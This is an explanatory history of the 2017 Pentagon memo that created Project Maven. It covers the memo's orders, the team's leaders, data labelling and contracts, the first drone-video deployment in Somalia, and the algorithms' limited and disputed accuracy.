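# Robert Work's April 2017 memo establishing Project Maven

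## The problem the memo was meant to solve

On 26 April 2017, Robert O. Work, then the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed a short Department of Defense memorandum, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work created the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (AWCFT), better known as Project Maven, because the military was recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The team's first task was to apply artificial intelligence to drone video in support of the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The memo is famous mostly for what grew out of it. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026), an excerpt from Manson's history of the project, reports that every branch of the US military now uses the Maven Smart System, a software platform that combines many data feeds to help find and choose targets. *How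 the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the same book, calls Maven arguably the military's most significant AI project and easily its most famous.

### The footage and the people who watched it

Project Maven started with full-motion video, which is continuous video from a drone's camera. The footage came from the ScanEagle, a small tactical drone, and from the MQ-1C Gray Eagle and MQ-9 Reaper, which are larger and fly at medium altitude. Allen (2017), who described the project in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* at the end of its first year, compared their pictures to Google Earth images. The video also preserved the hours before an event, so when a roadside bomb exploded in Iraq, an analyst could rewind the feed to see who had planted it and when, where that person had come from and where they had gone afterwards.

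Before a commander can use a camera's pictures, they go through what the military calls processing, exploitation and dissemination, or PED. Processing turns the raw signal into something a person can view. Exploitation means finding what matters in it, and dissemination means passing that on to those who need it. Exploitation was the bottleneck because a person had to look at the pictures.

Analysts mostly watched a screen, counted cars, people or activities, and typed the totals into PowerPoint or Excel. According to Allen, one drone produced many terabytes of data a day, and a team of analysts working around the clock could analyze only a fraction of it. The department already had thousands of people working on drone video and had for years been hiring analysts as fast as it could, but most of the sensor data still disappeared without anyone looking at it.

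Allen's figures are loose ("many terabytes", "a fraction"), but other accounts point the same way. The Department of Defense's 2017 news story *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* gives the volume as "millions of hours of video". On a podcast, Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson described a case in which five people stared at a screen of drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. This differs from the problem Allen stresses, which is that some video was never watched at all. Hiring more people might have eased that problem, but it is less clear that it would have done much to stop viewers from missing things.

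Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Air Force officer who directed the new team, told an intelligence conference in 2017 that adding 1,000 more analysts was "neither realistic nor feasible" with the money available, according to Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017). He did not promise to cut staff either. In an interview that November with OTH (*Over the Horizon*, an online military journal), he said that nobody had ever shown that such software reduced the number of people needed, and that he wanted to give analysts back their time for harder work, such as testing contrary views. Colonel Drew Cukor of the Marine Corps, who ran the project from day to day, said the goal was for one analyst eventually to do two or three times as much work. These aims conflict somewhat, because an analyst who covers three times as much video does not necessarily get more time to think.

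### Robert Work and the third offset

Work's interest in the subject came from thinking about China and had little to do with drone video. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), traces his career. He served 27 years as a Marine Corps artillery officer and retired as a colonel in 2001. He then spent most of a decade at a Washington think tank that had helped run war games against an opponent modelled on a rising China. He became Under Secretary of the Navy in 2009 and left in 2013 to head another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, where he co-wrote a report on preparing for war "in the Robotic Age". He returned to the Pentagon as deputy secretary, its second-highest post, on 1 May 2014.

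President Obama had appointed Work, who agreed to stay on under President Trump until a successor could take over. Trump had already named that successor when Work signed the memo. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, noted at the time that Work had to give up speeches and interviews as a holdover but had an unusual chance to carry his favourite projects into the new administration. He left in July 2017, less than three months after signing, and his approaching departure probably explains some of the hurry.

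The idea behind those projects was the "third offset". An offset is a use of technology to cancel out an opponent's advantage in something else. The United States relied on nuclear weapons in the early 1950s to make up for the Soviet bloc's larger conventional forces, and on precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the mid-1970s. Work thought that this second advantage was running out and that AI and autonomous machines, which can act with little or no human direction, would have to supply a third.

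Work set out his reasoning in Eliason's *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (2017), published three months before the memo. He said modern armies fight with "battle networks", which consist of sensors to find things, a command and communications system, weapons to act on what the sensors find, and logistics to support the rest. China and Russia had "very nearly achieved" parity with the United States in building these networks and in the range of their guided weapons. They had also spent heavily on cyber, electronic and anti-satellite capabilities to break up American networks. Because most US forces are based at home, he argued, an opponent fighting near its own territory would begin with an advantage in time and numbers. Work adopted an idea from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. He wanted to put AI into the network itself so that people would get relevant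 information sooner and could act on it faster.

China was Work's main concern. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that Work had concluded China had spent ten years studying American weak points in war and was finding ways around American firepower, and that aircraft carriers were becoming vulnerable as a result. This was not yet the official view. Work and others complained to the RAND researchers that the Obama White House would not accept language describing China as a potential adversary.

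Some of the historical case is shaky. As Gentile and colleagues point out, the Warsaw Pact never invaded western Europe, so nobody can show that either of the first two offsets would have worked in a war. But Work's more immediate claim, that rivals had caught up in guided weapons, does not depend on whether those offsets would have worked.

Work's interest in AI went beyond armed robots. Breaking Defense (2016) reported that he was far more interested in command and control than in drones, which he didn't mention in a talk of over an hour to an Air Force audience. He later described two kinds of autonomy to Manson. Autonomy "at rest" was a digital system that would use AI to find targets and act as a sort of mission control. Autonomy "on the move" meant AI aboard drones, uncrewed fleets and weapons. Software that picks out objects in video for an analyst is closer to autonomy at rest, but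 only a small part of what Work had in mind.

### From the Breakfast Club to a project

The third offset had little support inside the Pentagon at first. Many officials had heard similar promises under other names in the 1990s and expected to wait this one out. Work promoted it partly through an informal group called the Breakfast Club. Manson describes its members as intelligence and defence "higher-ups" who met to work out how the United States should keep its technological edge, and says Work dropped in. Gentile and colleagues, who interviewed people close to the group, describe more junior members. They were lieutenant colonels, colonels and their civilian counterparts, chosen because their superiors listened to them, and they prepared business for a more senior panel that Work co-chaired. The group met in Work's conference room twice a month, on Wednesdays at 8:30 in the morning. One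 of Work's aides estimated that about a third of the members believed in the strategy at the start, another third came because they had orders to, and the rest were sceptics who wanted to hear more.

Cukor was among those who attended, and he brought a different grievance. As an intelligence officer, he had gone into Kandahar, in Afghanistan, a few months after the attacks of 11 September 2001 with a computer so bulky that it took up a seat on the helicopter. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that it proved useful mainly as a heater. In her account, he came away convinced that American forces had sophisticated weapons but primitive ways of handling intelligence. Better intelligence software suited both Work, who was thinking about a future war with China, and Cukor, who was thinking at least as much about what had gone wrong in the wars he had served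 in.

By Manson's account, the Pentagon began looking for a suitable AI project in 2016. Cukor had the idea of using AI on drone video, and Work liked it and asked for a demonstration. According to Kraus, a colleague of Cukor's went to San Francisco and paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. It was crude, but it impressed Work, who formally approved the project in April 2017.

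But "Project Maven" already existed by then. Shanahan told OTH that it had been an effort of the Strategic Capabilities Office, under its director, Will Roper, to try out machine learning on images of the ground taken from above. The Pentagon had set up that office in 2012 to find quick and fairly cheap new uses for equipment it already owned; its best-known success was turning an anti-aircraft missile into an anti-ship weapon. Shanahan's people "joined forces" with Roper and continued under the Maven name. The project's two origin stories, one starting with Cukor's idea and the other with Roper's office, are compatible because Work wanted the new team to bring together AI efforts already under way in defence intelligence.

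Gentile and colleagues add that Maven was one of three "pathfinder" projects that Work hoped would show doubters what the third offset could do. Another applied machine learning to satellite imagery to help counter North Korean missiles, and the third was a centre for military and intelligence agencies to share information about space operations. Work had concluded from the history of the second offset that small successes win over large institutions. A pathfinder therefore had to succeed quickly, so the choice of problem was important.

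### Why drone video came first

According to Allen, leading AI experts in industry and universities had advised the department before the memo to find a narrowly defined problem with plenty of data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Counting vehicles in drone footage fit this advice well because the task was easy to state, the supply of video was enormous, and a miscounted car would seldom matter much.

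The technology was also further along in this area than in others. Companies already had computer vision, software that finds and classifies objects in images, and Cukor called the commercial state of the art "stunning". One presentation that Manson came across illustrated this with a James Bond film, with labels such as "motorbike" and "basket" appearing over the picture as Bond rode a motorcycle through a market.

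Worry about China prompted the project, but it began with the war on ISIS. Manson explains that this was where American forces were fighting and drones were flying, and so where the data came from. It was also where useful software might save lives soonest. Work argued to Eliason that the ability to build battle networks carries over from fighting extremists to fighting a great power.

The advice about low stakes is more doubtful, because it held for the counting but not for every possible use of the same video. Allen himself pointed out that drone footage can help establish whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities, and so whether US forces may attack them. Manson reports that the project's founders had targeting in mind from the outset, a claim that affects how to read the memo's wording.

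### How the software learns to find objects

Nobody can write a workable rule for what a truck looks like from the air in every light and from every angle, so programmers train a neural network to learn the pattern from examples. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations whose results depend on a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in an image as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. A system of the kind Maven needed then outputs boxes around parts of the image, each with a class, such as "vehicle", and a confidence score.

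Before training, the network's boxes are close to random. To produce labelled data, people mark each object of interest in a set of images with a box and a name. The training program then runs these images through the network, measures how far the network's boxes and names are from the human ones, and shifts each adjustable value slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many thousands of corrections, the network can usually handle images that nobody has labelled, provided they resemble the ones it trained on. The software treats video as a series of stills and checks them one by one, so it may detect an object in one frame and lose it in the next.

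That condition about resemblance causes much of the difficulty. According to Allen, a training set for drone video has to cover different altitudes, viewing angles and image resolutions, and both sparse and crowded scenes. AI systems can also make odd errors. Arati Prabhakar, who headed the Pentagon's research agency DARPA under Obama, liked to show a photograph of a baby clutching a toothbrush, which an AI system had captioned as a young boy holding a baseball bat. The usual remedy is to train on many varied, labelled examples, but the Pentagon's unwatched video had no labels. People would have to go through a good deal of it frame by frame to label it before the software could help.

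## What the memo ordered and who was put in charge

Work's memo is two pages long, and the list of recipients takes up much of the second. He gave the new team a small job involving drone video and, in a single sentence, the very large job of consolidating every AI project in defence intelligence.

### The orders

Work opened the Department of Defense memo by citing unnamed "numerous studies" to argue that the department should make more use of AI and machine learning against "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". He did not name the competitors either, although China worried him most. He called the department's efforts so far "tentative" and wanted it to do much more and move much faster.

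The team's objective was to turn the department's enormous volume of data into "actionable intelligence", meaning information specific enough for a commander to act on. That could cover almost anything the military collects, but the first task was far narrower. The team had to "field technology to augment or automate" PED for video from tactical and medium-altitude drones, in support of the campaign against ISIS. Fielding technology means delivering it to military users, so a laboratory demonstration would not count.

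Work left open whether the software should "augment" analysts, helping them as they watched the screen, or "automate" the work, taking some of it away from them. Shanahan, who had to carry out the order, told OTH in November 2017 that his people were careful with the word "automate" because decision makers might pull analysts away before the software was ready.

The team had three tasks. It had to organise the labelling of data and develop, buy or modify the algorithms. It had to work out what computing power it needed and how to get it. It also had to integrate the results, in 90-day sprints, with programs of record, which are military programmes with their own approved funding line in the defence budget. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)* (2019), a budget request, most of the military's systems for analysing intelligence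 predated modern AI and needed specialised work before an algorithm could run on them. Using existing programmes meant the team didn't have to win approval for a new system, but it did need the cooperation of the people who ran those programmes.

Work directed the team to begin with algorithms that would detect and classify objects and alert an analyst to them. Later sprints would add more advanced computer vision. Once these succeeded, the team would prioritise extending similar technology to other areas of defence intelligence. By early 2019 the budget request covered captured enemy material and acoustic intelligence as well as video.

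The order to consolidate was much broader. It applied to all initiatives in the Defense Intelligence Enterprise, the department's collection of intelligence organisations, that developed or used AI, automation, machine learning, deep learning or computer vision. The memo gave a new team with hardly any staff a formal claim on everyone else's projects, but it included no list of those projects, no deadline and no power over their budgets. The team did combine efforts with the Strategic Capabilities Office. Yet Allen reported in December 2017 that satellite imagery analysts were already working on their own version of Maven, so the consolidation had evidently made little progress.

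Work's memo set no date for getting software into the field and did not mention money. The 90 days in the memo are the length of a sprint. The team's leaders made the promise to deliver by the end of 2017, which Cukor announced in July and Shanahan repeated in November. Allen describes the goal as delivery to a combat zone within six months of the project receiving its funding, which fell at about the same time.

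### Who answered to whom

The team reported directly to Work and had to update him every month. The first update was due by 1 May, five days after he signed the memo. Nobody could have built anything by then, so Work presumably set the date to get people moving and to show other offices that he was watching.

Below Work, the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence oversaw the team and housed the project office that supported it. An executive steering group also provided oversight, with senior representatives from the under secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the military services and the department's General Counsel. It made sense to involve the services early because they operated the drones and many of the systems on which the software would have to run. Work did not explain why he included the department's lawyers, but buying commercial software for use in a war would have given them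 much to review.

Work added an "O-6 working group", named after the pay grade of colonels and Navy captains, with members from across the department and the intelligence agencies. Officers of this rank often run the offices that hold the data or manage the equipment, and together they can settle practical problems that would waste a more senior group's time.

Work named two overseers, the under secretary and the steering group, but did not say whose view would prevail if they disagreed. The department's acquisition chief and its office for independent weapons testing were on the list of recipients but had no guaranteed seat on the steering group, since the under secretary for intelligence decided which other offices could join. The list left out the regional commands that run American wars, including the one fighting ISIS.

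Even so, the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) found that the team frequently briefed both groups on its performance and finances.

### Shanahan, Cukor and the first six

Work made the Director for Defense Intelligence (Warfighter Support), who reported to the under secretary, the project's director. Shanahan held that post. He was an Air Force navigator with more than 2,800 flying hours and had previously commanded the 25th Air Force, an intelligence organisation. He became the project's public face.

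The memo does not mention a chief, but Cukor took that role. Manson says his colleagues turned his surname into a verb, and getting "Cukor-ed" meant having to work tremendous hours at his instruction. She told Hendrix that Cukor would not have his people break the law but did not mind so much if they broke policy. A colonel probably could not have run a project like that in the Pentagon without protection from much more senior people.

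The team started with six members. According to Allen, none of them was an expert in AI or even in computer science, and their first task was to build partnerships with AI specialists outside the department and with the analysts who watched drone video inside it. This made some sense, because most of what Work had ordered was buying, labelling and installing, and the people who knew how to build the algorithms mostly worked for companies and universities. But a team without specialists may struggle to judge what its suppliers are selling.

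Work put an AI project for the whole department under its intelligence office for convenience. Shanahan told OTH that Work had said to him, "This is not an intelligence thing. This is a department thing." According to Shanahan, Work gave the intelligence office the job because nobody else was doing it fast and at scale, and the department would decide later where to put the project and whether a joint program office should own it. This helps explain why the memo opens with the needs of the entire department but then gives orders almost entirely about intelligence.

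### What the arrangement bypassed, and its weak point

Allen contrasts Maven with the Pentagon's usual acquisition process, in which separate organisations define what a system must do, develop the technology, produce it and deploy it. Each finishes its part before the next begins, so the process takes years, and digital systems are often obsolete before anyone uses them. Maven's small team labelled data, built computing infrastructure, developed algorithms and collected user comments at the same time. If an analyst found a tool useless, the developers could find out while they could still change it. The team's direct line to Work also let it bypass layers of officials who might have delayed it.

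Allen thought this structure mattered as much to Maven's success as the AI did, and he urged the department to copy it. But he was writing within weeks of the first deployment, too early to know how well such a team would last.

The memo left the team subject to the rules on government contracts. Cukor said in July 2017 that the department's rapid acquisition authorities had given the team about 36 months to explore how best to work with industry. Those authorities already existed. The Office of the Secretary of Defense later described a contracting strategy that followed the standard acquisition regulations and policies for rapid prototyping. The DoD Inspector General examined four contracts and a cooperative agreement that the team and the Army awarded between 2018 and 2020, and found that officials managed them in line with the regulations. Maven saved time mainly by reducing hand-offs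 between offices.

Maven's weak point was its dependence on Work. *DOD Needs to Take Additional Actions to Promote Department-Wide Collaboration* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes an internal Pentagon study of four earlier cross-functional teams. The study concluded that such teams need a great deal of attention from senior leaders. In the cases it covered, the Secretary of Defense had personally met with the teams, backed them in public, put them ahead of other programmes and endorsed unusual ways of funding them. Work, Maven's sponsor, was a holdover who left on 14 July 2017, before a 90-day sprint starting the day he signed the memo would have ended.

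The project continued after Work left, and the permanent home he had given it in the intelligence office probably helped. But it still depended heavily on individuals. The Inspector General found that the team monitored its contractors closely but had never written down its procedures for doing so, which made lapses more likely as people left. The team supplied written procedures in October 2021, more than four years after Work founded it.

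### The missing directive and "section 911"

To give the team a firmer formal basis, Work ordered the department to convert his guidance within three months into a Directive-Type Memorandum, a temporary form of department-wide policy, for the deputy secretary to sign. Work left office twelve days before the 26 July deadline.

The department did issue the document, but late. The Inspector General calls it DTM 18-002 and reports that the deputy secretary used it to direct the team to contract with commercial industry. Its number suggests that it was issued in 2018, at least five months after the deadline, when Work was no longer deputy secretary. The exact date is uncertain. *Directive-Type Memorandums*, a list kept by the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name), dates DTM-18-003 to 9 April 2018, so Maven's document might be from earlier that year. But the numbers on the list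 do not always follow the dates. DTM-21-003, for example, is two months older than DTM-21-001. DTM 18-002 was no longer on the list in May 2026, so it had presumably expired or been replaced by then.

It is unclear whether the team was set up under a defence law that Congress had passed in December 2016, four months before the memo. Section 911 of that law required the Secretary of Defense to set up cross-functional teams whose leaders reported directly to the Secretary. Work also called his team cross-functional, but he did not cite the law, and the team reported to him.

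At first the Pentagon did not count Maven as a cross-functional team under section 911. GAO's *DOD Senior Leadership Has Not Fully Implemented Statutory Requirements* (2018) dates the Secretary's first such team, on personnel vetting, to August 2017, four months after Maven. By May 2018 officials counted ten teams, not including Maven. Maven's reporting line cannot fully explain the omission, because nine of the ten teams they did count reported to the department's Chief Management Officer rather than to the Secretary.

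By 2022, however, the Inspector General was calling Maven a "Secretary of Defense-Empowered" team, the Pentagon's term for a team under section 911. The department may have reclassified Maven by then. In December 2019 the Secretary issued criteria that allowed these teams to report to the deputy secretary, which would have fit Maven. But the public record contains no order designating Maven as such a team, and in 2017 its authority seems to have come only from the memo Work signed.

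### Whether the founders had targeting in mind

The word "targeting" does not appear in the memo, and early coverage took the text at face value. Breaking Defense (2017) said that the project was not Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and that it would begin by sorting through surveillance video. In July, according to the Department of Defense, Cukor told a technology conference that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon" and would complement the human operator. But in the same talk he said that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", a description that does not fit well with a tool for overworked analysts.

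Manson reports that Cukor and his backers wanted from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects. But for several years, she told The Wire China, nobody used the word "targeting" even in internal discussions. She says this was because AI targeting was controversial and almost untested, and because Maven had begun as an intelligence project, while targeting belonged to operations, a separate part of the military bureaucracy. The founders did not want the project to fail before it had properly started. In public, she told Hendrix, people said Maven had nothing to do with targeting.

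Part of her evidence is what the founders told her years later, when Maven was already famous for targeting, and people can easily come to believe they had planned what they ended up doing. Shanahan's 2017 interview with OTH does not have this problem. He said analysts could already see boxes and confidence scores on their screens but now needed "geo registration", which would "allow for targeting and other operational activities". Geo-registration matches points in a picture to positions on the ground, so an analyst who sees a truck in the frame also gets its location, which a commander needs to send a patrol, another drone or a missile. Shanahan also listed targeting among the problems he hoped to take on after video.

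This supports Manson's main claim, since Shanahan, the project's director, was talking about targeting less than seven months after Work signed the memo. It also suggests that the silence she describes was less complete than her sources remember, because he used the word twice in an interview for publication.

Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by targeting. Software might help a person find a truck, leaving people to work out who is in it, whether they may lawfully attack it and whether they should, or it might choose the truck as a target. Cukor's statement in July ruled out only software that chooses targets, which is consistent with a plan to help people find them. The broader claim that Maven had nothing to do with targeting is much harder to defend. Even software that only helps find targets can affect who gets attacked, because an analyst with three times as much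 video to cover will tend to look where the alerts appear.

Most plausibly, Work authorised a tool for analysing video, and the founders expected it to lead to targeting but had good reasons to keep this out of the memo. In the memo, he allowed the team to expand only into other areas of defence intelligence, so a targeting system for operations staff went beyond his order.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense later used less guarded language. Its 2019 budget request described the drone algorithms as "Automatic Target Recognition". Engineers have long used that term for software that picks out objects of interest in sensor data, so it does not prove that anyone was planning strikes. But the request also listed greater "lethality", through faster and better decisions by commanders, as one measure of the project's performance.

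## How the team carried out the order in 2017

When Work signed the memo in April 2017, the team had no budget and hardly any video that software could learn from. In early December, analysts with a special operations unit in a war zone were running the team's first algorithms on live drone footage. The team kept to its schedule, but the software was poor and its first users soon disconnected it.

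### Six months or seven

Accounts of the project's speed differ because they start counting at different points. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) puts the first funding from Congress two months after the memo, so around June. Allen counts six months from then to the deployment in early December. Shanahan was counting from April when he told OTH, up to three weeks before the deployment, that the team was "barely 7 months into this".

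| 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 April | Work signs the memo |
| Around June | Funding from Congress begins |
| July | Cukor announces the year-end goal; the team has yet to choose its algorithm developers |
| 16 November | Shanahan says the first algorithms will reach a unit within three weeks |
| Early December | Analysts start using the algorithms on video from ScanEagle drones |

By December the team had grown from six people to 12.

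### Getting the video and labelling it

The Pentagon had years of drone video, but much of it was useless for training. Manson told The Wire China that the team found old footage in cupboards but could not get it to work with current systems. The team had to persuade various groups to let it collect new video, including some from helicopters. Some of the archive must have been usable, though, because Government Executive reported that the team trained its algorithms on thousands of hours of old battlefield video from the Middle East.

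Moving the video was slow too. Richard Shultz, a professor at Tufts University, and General Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command, described the process in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Engineers bought multi-terabyte hard drives, mailed them to units in the field and asked for the units' richest video. The drives then went to the command's headquarters in Tampa, Florida. People there copied the video into a storage system, selected the useful parts, moved them to another system for labelling and put the results back on portable drives for the developers. Fifty or more drives were in circulation at any time. The military kept its data in separate stores, often at different levels of secrecy, so people had to make every transfer by hand.

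The first labellers were volunteers from the military services. They were inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The team then tried a series of companies, with mixed results. According to the Department of Defense, Cukor said in July that a labelling company would provide services on classified and unclassified networks so that the department's own workforce could label the data. Shanahan said that the company supplied software and training. Government staff therefore probably kept labelling much of the data themselves, with better tools.

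According to Allen, people had labelled more than 150,000 images by December, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so labellers can skip most of them. This lets 150,000 images cover far more footage than if people labelled every frame, which at 30 frames a second would cover less than an hour and a half.

Emails obtained by The Intercept (2019) show that Google, one of the project's contractors, sent images to a company called CrowdFlower for labelling in October 2017. CrowdFlower split such work into tiny tasks for people around the world. Websites of this kind can pay as little as $1 an hour. An account executive at the company confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military. The images were wide-area motion imagery, which can cover a whole town at once. Shanahan described that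 as a harder problem for a later stage, so the CrowdFlower labels probably contributed little or nothing to the algorithms the team deployed in December.

### Building and testing the algorithms

The Pentagon had spent billions of dollars moving its computing to the cloud, but Allen says none of that infrastructure suited AI, so the team had to build its own clusters of graphics processors. These processors are good at training neural networks because they do thousands of simple calculations at once.

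The team then hired four start-ups, two of them from Silicon Valley, and gave them all the same data. Shanahan called this "the Darwinism approach". Each company produced a different algorithm, and the team planned to use those that worked best on drone video and keep the others for different problems. A competition like this also partly protects a team without its own AI experts, because the team can compare results without having to judge each company's methods.

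In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson says that the developers started with models that had first learned to recognise things like the tiers of a wedding cake, bridal veils and a groom's suit. Reusing models this way is common because a network that can already pick out edges, textures and shapes in ordinary photographs needs fewer new examples to learn what a truck looks like from above.

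Cukor said in July that the immediate focus was on 38 classes of objects that mattered in the fight against ISIS. Shanahan planned three sprints, the first with a limited number of classes and types of drone, so the software deployed in December may have covered fewer than 38 classes. Reports of the trial mention people, vehicles and types of building.

Analysts tried early versions of the algorithms before the labelled data was complete. By mid-November the team had finished one round of testing and moved on to testing with small tactical drones. Shanahan did not say what score an algorithm had to reach to pass.

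The last step was to connect the software to a map. Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps program, worked out the map coordinates of the objects that Maven's algorithms had drawn boxes around in the video, which analysts had previously done by hand. All of this software ran on the computers that received the video, though the team hoped to put algorithms on the drones later. Shultz and Clarke say that the early software could show objects on a map, but users could not yet watch and track them there, which they had hoped to do.

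### Money and contracts

Allen put the project's cost at about $70 million. He gave no breakdown, but the team was paying for labelling, computers and the four start-ups, and also worked with a large internet company on wide-area imagery. He accepted that savings on salaries would not cover Maven's cost, but argued that later projects would benefit from its technology and infrastructure.

Many AI specialists had avoided defence work because they found the contracting slow, costly and painful. The team got help from the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), which the Pentagon had set up to bring in commercial technology faster. Shanahan also discussed possible partnerships with more than 300 people from companies and universities at an industry day in Maryland on 24 October, according to Air University.

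DIUx was known for using "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rules for government purchases. The unit, by then called the DIU, awarded 56 such agreements for prototypes in 2020. Whether Maven hired its four start-ups this way is unclear. Cukor said only that the team would choose developers by competition and had rapid acquisition authorities. The contracts are also hard to trace. Poulson reports in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that a Pentagon spokesperson justified deleting contract records partly by citing a rule that lists the kinds of contract action agencies may withhold.

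The DoD Inspector General's January 2022 evaluation shows more clearly how the team managed its suppliers, although it covers none of the 2017 purchases. It examined three contracts with ECS Federal, one with MORSE Corporation, and a cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon University and its academic partners. Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD* lists three contracts, worth more than $364 million, because it counts only those of ECS Federal, the project's main support contractor since September 2017.

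The evaluators confirmed that the team and two Army organisations had followed the rules, and described how the monitoring worked. The team was in touch with contractors every day, held long technical meetings every week and inspected the algorithms' performance at each round of testing and fielding. Its methods were unwritten partly because standard Pentagon practice didn't cover AI development, so the team had to devise many of its own. The team's chief was also the technical monitor for the contracts, working alongside an official from the Army Research Laboratory. The person under the most pressure to deliver therefore had a large part in judging the contractors' work, which the public version of the evaluation does not treat as a problem.

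The Inspector General recommended that the chief put the team's methods in writing, so that they would survive a move to another organisation. The team produced a description of roles, a standard operating procedure and an acquisition guide, and the Inspector General closed the recommendation. The Inspector General also recommended that the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Acquisition consider whether other programmes should adopt the methods. The assistant secretary agreed, but this recommendation stayed open until the Inspector General could see the results. Neither recommendation dealt with how well the algorithms worked. The Inspector General had also evaluated Maven in November 2019, but that report is classified.

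### Where the algorithms first ran

Government Executive placed the first deployment at "an undisclosed location in the Middle East", and Allen described it as part of the fight against ISIS. But Shanahan had told OTH in November that the first algorithms would go to special operations units in Africa. Manson told Hendrix that the algorithms went to Baledogle, in Somalia.

The trial site was almost certainly in Somalia. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* (2018), Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, an officer on the project, says that US forces in Africa had used Maven since December and that the team updated the algorithm there about six times in five days. Government Executive reported six updates in about eight days at the supposed Middle Eastern site, so the two articles probably describe the same trial. Shanahan also said the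 site had more scrub and fewer buildings than the Middle Eastern video the team had used for training. By May 2018 Maven was also processing ScanEagle video from Iraq, which may have added to the confusion about the location.

Allen's reference to ISIS is only loosely accurate. ISIS had a small branch in Somalia, but American forces there were mostly fighting al-Shabaab, an al-Qaeda affiliate.

Manson says the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. The project also faced resistance from the military services, and one of its members already knew a commander in Somalia.

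### How the first users reacted

A few days into the trial, Government Executive reported, the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. After just over a week and several updates, the figure was around 80 percent. Shanahan was especially proud of the updates, since military software usually takes far longer to change.

Users were less pleased with the software. Manson said early algorithms mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings, and a cloud for a school bus. The software also marked far too much, and the boxes it drew around objects flickered as it lost track of them from one frame to the next.

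Suppose a camera records 30 frames a second and a detector finds a truck in 80 percent of them, missing it in about six frames every second. If the misses are scattered, the box drawn around the truck blinks several times a second. If they come together, the box disappears for a fifth of a second. Developers can reduce the flicker by carrying a box over from one frame to the next, but that also keeps false boxes on the screen for longer.

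The operators soon stopped using the tool. In her book, quoted by Kraus, Manson writes that the software "may as well have been in a closet". Shultz and Clarke are more positive, writing that the first users, from a naval special warfare group, were not immediately impressed by its performance but could see its potential.

The team responded by sending a specialist who understood the work of watching drone video. The specialist worked among the analysts, in effect as free labour, and encouraged them to try the algorithms again. They also worked out how best to display the results. For example, a solid blob over a person might hide a weapon on their shoulder, while an open box would leave it visible.

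The breakthrough came during a live raid, when an algorithm marked someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even some of Maven's more sceptical supporters began to change their minds. On another occasion, Manson told Texas Public Radio, US forces were about to strike when people noticed a farmer crossing a field and called it off. They had taken about 40 seconds to see the farmer, and the software had done so much faster. Both cases suggest that the software could be useful, but they don't show how often, because people are more likely to remember successes like these than repeated errors such as marking rocks.

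### What 80 percent leaves out

The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret because Government Executive did not explain how the team measured it. It could be the share of real objects that the software found or the share of the boxes it drew that were correct, and these can be very different.

Kraus reports that even after the incident in the bushes, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. Shultz and Clarke put early accuracy at only around 50 percent, with many false detections. Both accounts could be compatible with the 80 percent figure. If a stretch of video shows 100 vehicles, and the software marks 80 of them correctly but also draws 100 boxes around rocks and trees, it has found 80 percent of the vehicles, yet 56 percent of its boxes are wrong. An analyst would spend more time dismissing mistakes than looking at vehicles. The 80 percent figure may also have come from a few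 unusually good days.

Manson told The Wire China that the team struggled to say whether algorithms were better or worse than humans because it had no measure of how well humans did the same task. An 80 percent detection rate would be much better than that of tired analysts who found half the vehicles, but worse than that of analysts who found nearly all of them. In later tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

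Maven's supporters thought such comparisons were unfair because an algorithm could search far more territory than any person and leave people to check what it found. The argument is reasonable only if false alarms are rare enough for the people checking to keep up.

In December 2017, Allen called Maven a "frankly incredible success" and said its users praised it strongly. He was right about the project's speed. But some operators disconnected the software, which is harder to reconcile with that praise, although he may have heard from people who were reacting to its potential. He also concluded that existing AI was ready to transform many national security missions, but Maven's record in new places gave that claim little support.

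### New terrain

The software had already struggled when the scenery changed to the scrub and animals of Somalia. The team eventually got the algorithms working fairly well in deserts, but accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different.

Detection scores also dropped in Ukraine in 2022, to between 10 and 30 percent, when the United States was using Maven to help Ukrainian forces find Russian targets. The algorithms could not recognise tanks or objects in the snow. They also couldn't distinguish an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for checking whether a strike had worked.

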